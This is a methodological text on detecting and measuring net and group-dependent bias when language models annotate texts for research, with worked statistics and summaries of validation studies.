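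Programs often print a symmetry test next to these two. It checks whether the model confuses each pair of labels equally often in both directions, which can fail to hold even when every label keeps its correct share. Suppose the model turns 20 "support" replies into "oppose", 20 "oppose" replies into "neutral" and 20 "neutral" replies into "support", and makes no other errors. The symmetry statistic is then 60, a very large value, because each confusion occurs in only one direction. But every label keeps its correct share, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero. None of these joint tests suits a question that allows several labels per text, for which researchers need a separate McNemar test for each label.

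If the joint test is significant, researchers can test each label separately to find where the bias lies. *Neurosurgical literature classification* followed this sequence when it compared three automated methods of sorting medical papers against labels from two trainee surgeons. But testing more labels produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real bias, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

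The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data* ran McNemar tests on 23 medical attributes and lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.002. For the three consultation labels the threshold is 0.0167, which "oppose" only just meets with a p-value of 0.016. Similarly, if a team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the smallest measured bias, that result is partly due to chance, and the team needs a fresh sample to learn how biased the prompt is.

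### Precision, recall and the frequency ratio

Many papers report precision and recall for each label but not the net bias. The direction of the bias is still easy to recover. Recall and precision both start from the texts that the model and the coder agree are a yes, but recall divides them by the coder's total and precision by the model's:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{48}{60} = 0.80 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{48}{78} = 0.62$$

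Since the numerators are identical, recall is larger exactly when the coder's total is smaller than the model's. So a model over-assigns a label in the sample whenever its recall exceeds its precision, and under-assigns it whenever precision is higher. (If the two never agree on a yes, both scores are zero and reveal nothing.)

F1 cannot show the direction of the bias, because precision and recall enter it symmetrically. If the 30 and the 12 in the table were swapped, the net bias would go from +4.5 to −4.5 points, but F1 and Cohen's kappa would stay the same. *Not in My Backyard* similarly warns that these scores can hide a shift in prevalence.

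Tai and Li resample the texts many times and recalculate the gap between precision and recall each time, which gives a 95% interval for the gap. They flag the label with the largest gap if its interval excludes zero. This works well as a screen, and they use it only for that. It would be too lenient as a test, since the largest of twelve gaps will often look large by chance.

Weather forecasters use a frequency ratio, which here is the model's count divided by the coder's, or 78/60 = 1.3. An approximate 95% interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is √(number of disagreements / (model's count × coder's count)). In the example, the interval for the ratio is 1.08 to 1.57.

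The ratio is easy to misread when a label is rare. Suppose that in another sample of 400 texts the coder used a label twice and the model used it five times, with one text in common. The ratio is 2.5, but it is based on only five disagreements, and its interval runs from about 0.6 to 10. The net bias is only 0.75 percentage points. If the coder never used the label, the ratio is undefined. Reporting both counts with the ratio prevents most misreadings.

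### Rare labels and weighted samples

If 1% of texts have a label, a random sample of 400 will contain only about four of them. The sample may be large enough to rule out a large net bias in percentage points, but not to estimate what share of the texts with the label the model misses. To estimate a recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 60 texts that have the label, so they would have to annotate around 6,000 randomly chosen texts.

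Most researchers therefore oversample texts that are likely to have the label. This makes good use of coders' time, but the raw figures from such a sample can be badly wrong. In an invented case, a model labels 600 of 10,000 letters as containing a rare objection. The researchers draw 200 letters from those 600 and 200 from the remaining 9,400. Coders find the objection in 120 of the first 200 and in 8 of the other 200. Judging by the raw totals, the model seems to over-assign the label heavily, because it applied the label to half the sample and the coders applied it to only 32%.

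To repair this, the researchers give each letter a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Each letter from the 600 stands for three letters, and each letter from the 9,400 stands for 47:

| | Raw sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's share** | 50% | 6.0% |
| **Coders' share** | 32% | 120 × 3 + 8 × 47 = 736 letters, or 7.4% |
| **Net bias** | +18 points | −1.4 points |
| **Precision** | 60% | 60% |
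| **Recall** | 94% | 49% |

Weighting has changed the sign of the estimated bias, because the eight letters that the model missed in the sample represent 376 letters in the collection. The weighted estimate depends heavily on those eight, so it is uncertain by about 2.6 points in each direction, slightly more than with a simple random sample of the same size. Splitting the sample equally between the two piles is therefore a poor design for measuring net bias.

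Sampling did not distort precision in this example because the researchers sampled by the model's label. Sampling by an existing reference label, as Tai and Li did, distorts precision but not recall. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which concerns detecting money laundering, gives an extreme case. A program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on a test set with two innocent transactions for each illicit one, but 0.123% on the full data. Weighting recovers the 0.123% figure.

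A better design stratifies the sample by a variable that predicts where the misses are. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that gives each paragraph of interview notes a probability of being about wages. The researchers divided the paragraphs into ten bands by that probability and simulated drawing 60 from each. After weighting, the average estimate of recall was almost the same as with random sampling, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 instead of 0.034.

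The weights must also match the quantity that the study reports. Pinterest's figure is a share of views, so a widely seen post counts for more than an obscure one. Dobi and colleagues point out that if the model makes more errors on popular posts, error rates from a sample that counts all posts equally will misstate the bias. Weights cannot correct for a keyword filter, because they divide by each text's chance of selection, which is zero for texts the filter excludes. *The Measurement Revolution?* suggests instead scoring every text by its similarity in meaning to a short query and giving high-scoring texts a better chance of selection. The weights then work as long as every text has some chance of being selected.

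### Reading the errors

The counts show the direction of a bias but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers have to read the 30 texts that only the model labelled yes, then the 12 that only the coder labelled yes. One misunderstanding may account for most of the surplus. If 20 of the 30 texts describe strikes, for example, and the codebook excludes strikes, the researchers know to check whether the prompt makes that exclusion clear.

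Some of the 42 disagreements will turn out to be the coder's mistakes. Correcting only these tilts the comparison in the model's favour, because nobody has looked for mistakes among the 358 texts on which the model and the coder agree. Rereading a random sample of those as well makes the comparison fairer.

Researchers should publish the numbers of both false positives and false negatives, since the net bias alone doesn't show how many errors there were. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports both for a model that checked recommended items against catalogues. The model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, for a net bias of −4 points.

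### The Alternative Annotator Test

Some researchers have a different aim, which is to show that a model can take a human annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure for this and presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. It has no correct answers to compare with, only the labels of at least three people on 50 to 100 texts:

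1. Set one human annotator aside. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model. Do the same for the annotator set aside.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as that annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both. Over all the texts, this gives two proportions, $\rho^f$ for the model and $\rho^h$ for the human.
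3. Use a t-test to check whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this with each annotator set aside in turn, and correct the p-values for multiple testing by the Benjamini–Yekutieli method.
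5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beats. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

A model can pass this test and still have a large net bias. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 texts are borderline, and coders label these at random while the model always labels them as protests. With three coders, everyone ties on the clear texts. On a borderline text, the model matches the other two coders better than the coder set aside does one time in eight, and worse one time in eight. So $\rho^f$ and $\rho^h$ are both about 0.975, and even the strictest allowance of 0.1 is more than four standard errors. The model will typically beat all three coders, although it labels 40% of the texts as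 protests and they label 30%.

Passing is even easier when a label is rare. Suppose three crowd workers agree that 5 texts in 100 report a protest. An annotator that always answers "no" matches them on the other 95, which is enough to pass with the allowance of 0.1, even though it never finds a protest. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and propose giving more weight to texts with rare labels. The weighting helps with this annotator, but not with the borderline texts.

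An annotator with an ideal score can still have net bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible annotator under their test always gives the majority label. If exactly one coder in three says yes to each of 30 texts in a set of 100, those texts add 10 percentage points to the average coder's yes rate, but nothing to the rate of an annotator that follows the majority.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every text. Their test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks that Krippendorff's alpha does not fall by more than a small margin. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. But this test also measures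 agreement. On the protest texts, replacing one of three coders with the biased model would raise alpha slightly, so the model would pass with enough texts.

Both tests are meant to show whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is useful to know before handing over a task. Researchers can also use the same labels to calculate the model's net bias relative to the average coder, and a study that reports prevalence should include that figure.

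### Checks that need no human labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect and contain mistakes, so researchers have looked for ways to check a model without them. One method is to change the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the labels. When Li shuffled the answer options and reversed the question, about half of the labels that had matched the experts in rare categories proved unreliable. An accuracy score would have counted all of them as correct. If a harmless change of wording moves a label's share from 10% to 15%, at least one of the two wordings must produce a biased count. But a steady share doesn't rule out bias, because the model can be biased in the same way under both wordings.

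In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026), Federal Reserve economist Hansen proposes a way to check a label by generating text from it. A model labels a passage, say as "positive", and then writes new passages from that label. The label counts as valid if the new passages are close enough in meaning to the original. This test would be meaningless if the model wrote much the same text for every label, so Hansen first requires that the model recover the right label from its own generated passages and that passages generated from different labels be clearly distinct.

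Hansen identifies one kind of error that the checks miss. If a model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the errors cancel and every check succeeds. Hansen considers this very unlikely, and a complete reversal surely is, but a milder version is easier to imagine. Suppose the codebook excludes strikes from protests but the model counts them. The model may label a strike as a protest and also write about strikes when told to describe a protest, so the reconstruction would look good despite the labeling error.

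Comparing several models is more informative, but only when they differ. If one model labels 30% of the texts as protests and another labels 10%, at least one must be off by 10 points or more. If both label 30%, they may be right or they may share a bias, and researchers have evidence that different models often make the same errors. Three models that all count strikes as protests would agree with one another, keep their answers when the prompt changes and reconstruct their texts convincingly, so only a comparison with labels that follow the codebook would reveal the bias.

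Disagreement between models is still a good guide to where human effort should go. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most on the texts that also divided their human coders. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, built a procedure on the same idea. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and each remark received a disagreement score:

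$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. The score is 0 when all the models agree, 1 when each gives a different label, and 0.39 when six models split evenly between two labels. Experts labelled a selection of high-scoring remarks and explained their reasons. A model then used the explanations to rewrite an early codebook. The models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time with the rewritten codebook, compared with 57.8% with a codebook that experts had revised over six months.

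As He and colleagues note, the score does not show which label is wrong. The high-scoring texts also cannot serve as the validation sample, because they leave out every text to which the models give the same wrong label. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample coded by hand, and only then using disagreement between models to find further difficult texts.

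## Errors that depend on the groups being compared

Most studies that label texts then compare groups of them, such as interviews with refugees and interviews with their hosts, or the manifestos of two parties. A model whose errors cancel out over the whole collection can still get such a comparison wrong. This happened with the ministry's letters about a bill, even though the error rates were the same for organisations and individuals. When the rates differ between groups, the comparison can go wrong in more ways. *Differential error* is error whose rate depends on the feature of the text or its author that distinguishes the groups being compared.

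The term "differential" comes from epidemiology. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification non-differential if, for example, exposed and unexposed people are equally likely to get a wrong diagnosis. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reserves "differential" for errors in an explanatory variable, and uses "systematic" for errors in an outcome that correlate with an explanatory variable. It also reviewed studies that had classified texts automatically and found that they almost never discussed or corrected either kind of error.

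### How errors shrink a difference or create one

When the model's error rates are the same for both groups, as in the ministry's letters, the measured difference between the groups equals the true difference multiplied by $1-f-m$, where $f$ is the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate. The difference keeps its direction as long as the model does better than chance, and a true difference of zero stays zero.

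Unequal rates can produce a gap from nothing. Suppose that 20% of the texts in each of two groups have a label and that the model misses a fifth of those in both, but that its false positive rate is higher in group B:

| | True share | False positive rate | Correctly labelled | False positives | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 20% | 5% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| **Group B** | 20% | 15% | 16% | 12% | 28% |

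The model's labelling errors account for the entire 8-point difference. A larger collection would only make the difference look more certain. With 1,000 texts in each group, it is already more than four standard errors from zero.

In general, if group 1 has error rates $f_1$ and $m_1$ and group 2 has $f_2$ and $m_2$, the reported difference is

$$\hat{\pi}_1-\hat{\pi}_2=(1-f_1-m_1)(\pi_1-\pi_2)+(1-\pi_2)(f_1-f_2)-\pi_2(m_1-m_2)$$

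The first term is the true difference after shrinkage, and the other two are the difference that unequal errors create. The difference created by errors can outweigh the true one. If only 10% of group B's texts had the label, the model would still apply it to 21.5% of them, against 20% of group A's, even though the label would be half as common in B as in A. A statistical correction has to use each group's own error rates, because applying the average rates to both groups in the table would widen the false gap from 8 points to 11.

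If a model makes no false positives and misses the same share of cases in both groups, the difference between the groups shrinks but the ratio stays correct. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows in simulations that small departures from these conditions can bias the ratio. With no false positives and equal detection rates, the estimated odds ratio was at most 3% off. When tests caught 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, it was 9% too high, and with the two rates swapped it was 4% too low. A false positive rate of just 1% made it 8% to 38% too high, because most people were uninfected and could therefore test falsely positive.

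High accuracy gives little protection. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, about half of them on a new antibiotic, and three annotators who recorded whether each patient's notes mentioned an adverse reaction. The true effect of the drug, on the log-odds scale of a logistic regression, was 1.0:

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of labels reversed at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
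| Misses 25% of reactions on the new drug, 1% on the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions on the new drug, 30% on the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Of the three annotators, the least accurate gave the closest estimate of the drug's safety. The other two had almost the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

### Testing errors against speakers' characteristics

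Researchers who have reference labels and know who wrote each text can test for this problem. They subtract the reference label from the model's, which gives +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a match. Then they regress these errors on the authors' characteristics:

$$e_i=\hat{y}_i-y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{i1}+\dots+\beta_kx_{ik}+u_i$$

An F-test checks whether the $k$ characteristics together explain more of the variation in the errors than chance would:

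$$F=\frac{(RSS_0-RSS_1)/k}{RSS_1/(n-k-1)}$$

$RSS_0$ is the sum of squared deviations of the errors from their overall average, and $RSS_1$ is the sum of squared residuals from the regression. When the same regression is run with the model's labels as the outcome, each coefficient equals the one for the reference labels plus the one for the errors. In the example of groups A and B, the error coefficient for B is 0.08, which is the false gap of 8 points. If a validation sample of 500 texts per group matched those error rates exactly, $F$ would be 13.7, above the 5% threshold of about 3.9. With 100 texts per group, $F$ would be 2.7, and the test would not detect the false gap.

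Comparing bias between groups requires a larger validation sample than estimating overall bias. When a sample is split equally between two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their net biases is about twice the margin for the overall net bias. Reducing it to the overall margin takes four times as many texts.

A significant F-test shows that the comparison is biased, but not that the error rates differ. The regression would also have detected the opposite biases in the ministry's letters, where the rates were identical. Researchers have to compare the false positive and false negative rates group by group to find out whether they differ.

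Ashwin and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar. The interviewers had asked 2,407 parents what they hoped for their eldest child. Trained sociologists labelled 789 of the transcripts, and the analysis used 19 of their codes, such as religious aspirations or low ambitions for the child's education. Ashwin and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 apply the same codes, with a definition and four worked examples for each. For comparison, they also trained a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels.

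They then regressed each method's errors on the parents' refugee status, age, sex, education, income, history of trauma and other characteristics. The F-test found evidence of bias in one of the 19 codes for the small classifiers, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level, and strong evidence in many codes for the language models. The sociologists' labels showed low educational ambition significantly more often among refugees than among hosts, while the labels from gpt-3.5-turbo showed it less often among refugees, though not significantly. The gpt-3.5-turbo labels also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this.

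This is good evidence that those models would have misled a researcher about those interviews, but weaker evidence about why. The codes were rare, the language models over-assigned most of them, and the transcripts had been machine-translated into English. The small classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from the same sociologists who supplied the reference labels. Some of the bias that the F-test detected could therefore be ordinary shrinkage from a high error rate, although shrinkage cannot explain a false difference between parents of boys and parents of girls.

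Ashwin and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Sociological Methods & Research* in May 2025. They kept the main finding but softened their advice about training a bespoke model rather than using an LLM, from "probably preferable" in 2023 to "may be preferable". The keywords now include Llama 3, a model family from 2024.

Newer models don't always fail in this way. Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked where GPT-5's errors fell when it sorted uses of the verb "consider". On its first task it made 14 errors, spread over ten decades between the 1820s and the 2010s. That is too few to rule out a pattern, but any pattern would have little effect on comparisons within the sample. A group's net bias cannot exceed its error rate, which was at most 1.5% for any type of text. A comparison between two types could therefore be wrong by at most 3 percentage points, even if all the errors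 in one type went one way and all the errors in the other went the opposite way.

### Replacing human labels in published studies

Yang and Wang repeated two finished studies with models' labels in place of the human ones, each time using eight models, including several from 2025. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Human graders' scores for the pupils' social studies essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects between 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) and 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B). The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120b, produced only a modest effect. All the models understated the effect, but noisy scoring would shrink a standardised effect even if a model graded both groups of pupils alike.

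The second case is harder to explain by noise. Crowd workers had read fragments of economic news from Russian state television and recorded whether each one attributed the news to Russian officials. By their labels, good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to officials. Some of the models reproduced that result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it, attributing bad news to officials more often than good news. Equal error rates on good and bad news can't reverse a difference unless the annotator does worse than chance. Unless the reversals are sampling error, these two models must have had different error rates on good news than on bad.

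*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) found a difference in language models' labels where the human labels showed none. For an earlier study of whether people discuss politics differently under satirical videos than under other news videos, Boukes had 2,459 YouTube replies coded by hand. The new study gave these replies to GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with five prompts, making 20 annotators in all. One prompt came from the original codebook, three were variants of it written by GPT-4o, and the fifth came from another research team's instructions to crowd workers. One of the three variants changed only the punctuation. The paper is an extended abstract and gives detailed results mainly for one question, whether a reply was rational.

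Nearly all the annotators were 84% or 85% accurate at judging whether replies were rational, and the exceptions all used the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the annotators differed widely in the share of replies they labelled rational. This share differed significantly from the human share for all but four annotators, all of which used Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 labelled too few replies rational with the codebook prompt and its variants. The crowd-worker prompt raised the share.

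Stolwijk and colleagues then tested whether the labels correlated with the type of video. By the human labels, rational replies were about as common under satire as under news, with no significant correlation. All 20 model annotators found a positive correlation, which differed significantly from the human result for all except those given the crowd-worker prompt. Equal error rates on both types of video would not have created a difference, so the models probably made different errors on replies to satire than on replies to news.

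### Do the models share their errors?

If 20 annotators made their mistakes independently, a researcher could compare several and expect the odd ones to stand out. To see whether they did, Stolwijk and colleagues counted how many of the 20 matched the human label on each reply. All 20 matched it on about a fifth of the replies, and at least 15 matched it on about 80%. They then tried to reproduce this pattern with four sets of 20 simulated annotators, each about 85% accurate:

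1. Annotators in the first set started from the human labels and reversed a random 15% of them. All 20 would then match the human label on only about 4% of replies ($0.85^{20}$), far fewer than the real fifth. Yet on nearly every reply at least 13 of the 20 would match it, which was true of only about 80% of replies with the real models.
2. Perhaps a fifth of the replies were simply easy. Annotators in the second set made no mistakes on those and spread their errors over the rest. This reproduced the fifth with full agreement, but on the remaining replies the simulated annotators still matched the human labels much more often than the models did.
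3. Annotators in the third set started from the label that most of the models had chosen, and reversed a random 15%. Full agreement with the human labels again almost disappeared.
4. Annotators in the fourth set also started from the models' majority label, but made no changes to the easy replies. This set fitted the real pattern best.

On the harder replies, the models' labels scatter around a shared answer that often differs from the human one. A researcher who switched from one of these models to another, or took a majority vote, would keep much of the same deviation. But the 20 annotators were only four models with five prompts each, and three of those prompts were rewordings of a fourth. A model will repeat its own mistakes when the wording barely changes, so some of the clustering does not reflect agreement between different models. The simulations also cannot show whether the models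 or the human coders were wrong on the replies where they disagreed.

For rationality, the annotators with higher F1 scores had correlations further from the human one. Most researchers would choose the combination of model and prompt with the highest F1, which would have made this comparison worse. Across all the questions together, F1 and bias were not significantly related, although the relation looked positive within single questions.

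Some of this may be an effect of noise. An annotator that labels at random has a correlation near zero with everything, including the type of video. Since the human correlation for rationality was also near zero, a very poor annotator would look unbiased on this measure, while a better one could show a larger error. If the true difference had been large, the poor annotator would have missed it. The finding is still a good reason not to use F1 as evidence that a comparison is reliable, but it doesn't mean that researchers should prefer annotators with low scores.

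### Different texts, or different treatment of the same text

Error rates can differ between groups simply because the groups write differently. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that longer passages drew more false positives. Each standard deviation of extra length cut the odds of correctly withholding a label by 42%. At that rate, a model with a 5% false positive rate on one group's texts would have a rate of about 8% on another group's texts if they were one standard deviation longer, even if the writers' identity had no effect on its labels.

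Errors that depend on dialect have been documented for longer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The problem came partly from the human labels used to train the classifiers, since coders were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. If the reference labels contain a differential error and the model reproduces it, the two sets of labels match, so the F-test does not detect the error.

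Researchers can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the group by changing only the group's name. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, each with seven versions about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they had four current models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) label every version. All four had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95.

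Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women (nearly 10%). Its false negative rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average rate for the same sentences about the other six groups. For DeepSeek, the difference was 4.4 points. A study that used either model to compare hate against women with hate against other groups would understate the hate against women.

The models' stated reasons differed by target group. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a protected group. A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song examined for Hy4, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label. HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt reduced the excess misses on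 women only to 6.7 points, and the change was not significant. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses on immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when it was added.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 texts about Black people that it wrongly flagged contained slurs that members of the group use about themselves, and the test suite includes such texts only for some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess in the false positive rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval that barely excluded zero.

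Both kinds of error distort the comparison in a study of real posts. If one group's posts contain more reclaimed slurs, the model will apply the label too often to that group, even if it labels otherwise identical sentences the same way for every group. Swapping names in a template reveals one cause, but measuring the total effect requires a validation sample from the posts being studied. The templates are also short and artificial, and the four models are inexpensive ones from Chinese companies. The result shows that the problem exists in some 2026 models with excellent scores, but it doesn't establish that the strongest models have it.

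### Party names and other cues

A name in the text can shift the label even when the rest of the sentence is unchanged. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) presented 200 immigration statements from Austrian election manifestos, each without a party name and with each of four party names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B labelled every version as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration.

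Naming the Greens raised the probability of the label "positive" by 13.9 percentage points on average. Naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points and raised "negative" by 17.2. A study comparing the two parties would therefore find a gap of about 30 points in positive statements even if both had written the same sentences. Ten human coders in the original 2018 experiment had also reacted to these two names. The names of the two centrist parties affected the models but not the coders. GPT-4o agreed less with the human coders on statements carrying the Freedom Party's name (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37) than on those carrying the Social Democrats' (0.68).

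Telling the models to disregard the party did not remove the effect. Taking party names out of the texts before labelling is a better precaution, though a model may still recognise a party from its style. The effect depended on the subject. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with 200 statements on mostly less divisive issues, party names made no systematic difference.

"We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means different things from a Green and from a Freedom Party candidate, and a coder who knows the speaker's party may understand it better. Using the party's name is therefore reasonable if the codebook defines the label by what the speaker meant. But in a study of how far apart the parties are, filling in vague statements with expectations about each party partly assumes the result. GPT-4o's label changes were also more one-sided than those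 of human coders. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of the statements it had labelled neutral without a name to positive and none to negative, while human coders changed similar shares in both directions.

Related experiments asked models to rate the quality of texts or their agreement with them, rather than apply a codebook. According to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Germani and Spitale found in 2025 that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China". *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested more recent models on texts with different author labels. Claude on average gave higher scores to texts labelled as the work of rival companies' models, while Gemini gave them lower scores. For Claude, the effect on a text about chess was almost three times its average. Author labels therefore still affect recent models,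 but not in one predictable direction.

### Groups of coders and groups of authors

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict much of this. It concludes that under-representing particular groups' views is "not a substantial concern" when models annotate texts. The study used four English datasets in which people of known gender, race and education had judged whether comments were toxic or offensive, or whether emails were polite. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the same texts with three prompts each, and the researchers used a regression to estimate what made a model agree with a given person.

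Demographics had little effect, with estimates from 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference between two groups. The direction varied by dataset, as the models agreed more with white people about offensiveness and politeness but less with them about toxicity in one dataset. By far the best predictor was how much people disagreed with one another about the text. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result on three other datasets, where none of 21 tests for differences between groups of human annotators remained significant after correction. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of Black evaluators' labels and with 23% to 30% of other groups'.

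These findings are compatible with those from Cox's Bazar and YouTube because the studies compared different kinds of groups. Brown and colleagues compared how well the model agreed with different groups of coders, while Ashwin and colleagues compared its errors on texts produced by different groups of people. A model can agree equally well with male and female coders and still make more false positives on refugees' interviews than on hosts'.

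In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the identity that the prompt assigned to the model. Assigning an identity, such as Muslim or non-Muslim annotator, changed about 2% to 12% of the hate-speech labels given by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Li's harmless rewordings changed at least as many labels in another task, so it is unclear how much of this change comes from identity.

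Brown and colleagues' main finding is that models do worst on texts that people disagree about. This suggests how differential error can arise, because such texts may be more common in one group than in another. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of clear texts and 25% of ambiguous ones, whoever wrote them. If 10% of one group's texts are ambiguous and 40% of another's, the model's error rates will be 7% for the first group and 13% for the second. Whether the extra errors distort the comparison depends on the balance of false positives and false negatives, which can change with the question.

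## How one model's bias changes from question to question

A model that assigns a label too often on one question can assign one too rarely on the next. Kotte, whose 2026 audit contained the hate-speech case with cancelling errors, asked the same three models six questions about tweets. The models were Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, all open models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

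The tweets came in sets of 280 to 860 from TweetEval, a benchmark with human labels. Two questions were about harmful content and asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it was offensive. The others asked for the author's stance on abortion, the tweet's sentiment and emotion, and whether it was ironic. Kotte used four prompts for every question. One gave only the task, one stressed safety and fairness, one told the model to act as a deterministic classification function, and one let it reason briefly before answering.

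### Opposite errors on three questions

Kotte reports the direction of the errors for three of the six questions. These are the results with the plain prompt, together with the vanishing point, the true share at which each model's count would be correct:

| Label and true share | Model | False negative rate | False positive rate | Net bias | Vanishing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate speech** (43.0%) | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 0.0 points | 43% |
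| | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | +32.2 points | 92% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | +27.6 points | 89% |
| **Offensive** (about 28%) | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | about −18 points | 4% |
| | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | about +3 points | 35% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% | about +6 points | 41% |
| **Against abortion** (67.5%) | Zephyr | – | – | −39.6 points | – |
| | Mistral | – | – | −23.6 points | – |
| | Qwen2.5 | – | – | −23.6 points | – |

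Kotte does not state the true share of offensive tweets, so the 28% is an estimate. It is the value at which the error rates reproduce all three models' published macro-F1 scores (macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label). The net biases in those rows are calculated using this estimate.

Mistral's bias ranges from +32 points on hate speech to −24 on opposition to abortion, and Zephyr's ranges from zero to −40. Anyone who had tested Mistral only on hate speech would have expected it to overcount on other questions too. From its labels, they would then have reported that most of the abortion tweets did not oppose abortion, when two thirds did.

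Zephyr's zero is the result of cancellation, as the net-bias formula confirms:

$$b = (1-0.430)\times 0.239 - 0.430\times 0.316 = 0.136 - 0.136 = 0$$

Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of them and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285, so it also labelled 215 as hateful. The exact match is partly luck, since with 136 disagreements the 95% interval for the net bias is about 4.6 percentage points on either side of zero.

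Letting Zephyr reason first reduced its false negative rate on hate speech to 20.2% and raised the share of tweets it labelled hateful to 47.0%, so its false positive rate must have been about 22%. Both error rates fell, but the share labelled hateful went from exactly right to 4 points too high because false positives now outnumbered false negatives.

The prompts changed the size of the larger biases but never their direction. Mistral over-assigned "hate speech" by 22 to 32 points depending on the prompt, and Qwen2.5 by 25 to 28. All three models under-assigned "against" with every prompt, by 13.6 points (Mistral with reasoning) to 42.5 points (Zephyr with the safety prompt). No single prompt helped every model. Reasoning raised Mistral's share of "against" by 10 points, towards the true figure, but lowered Qwen2.5's by 3.

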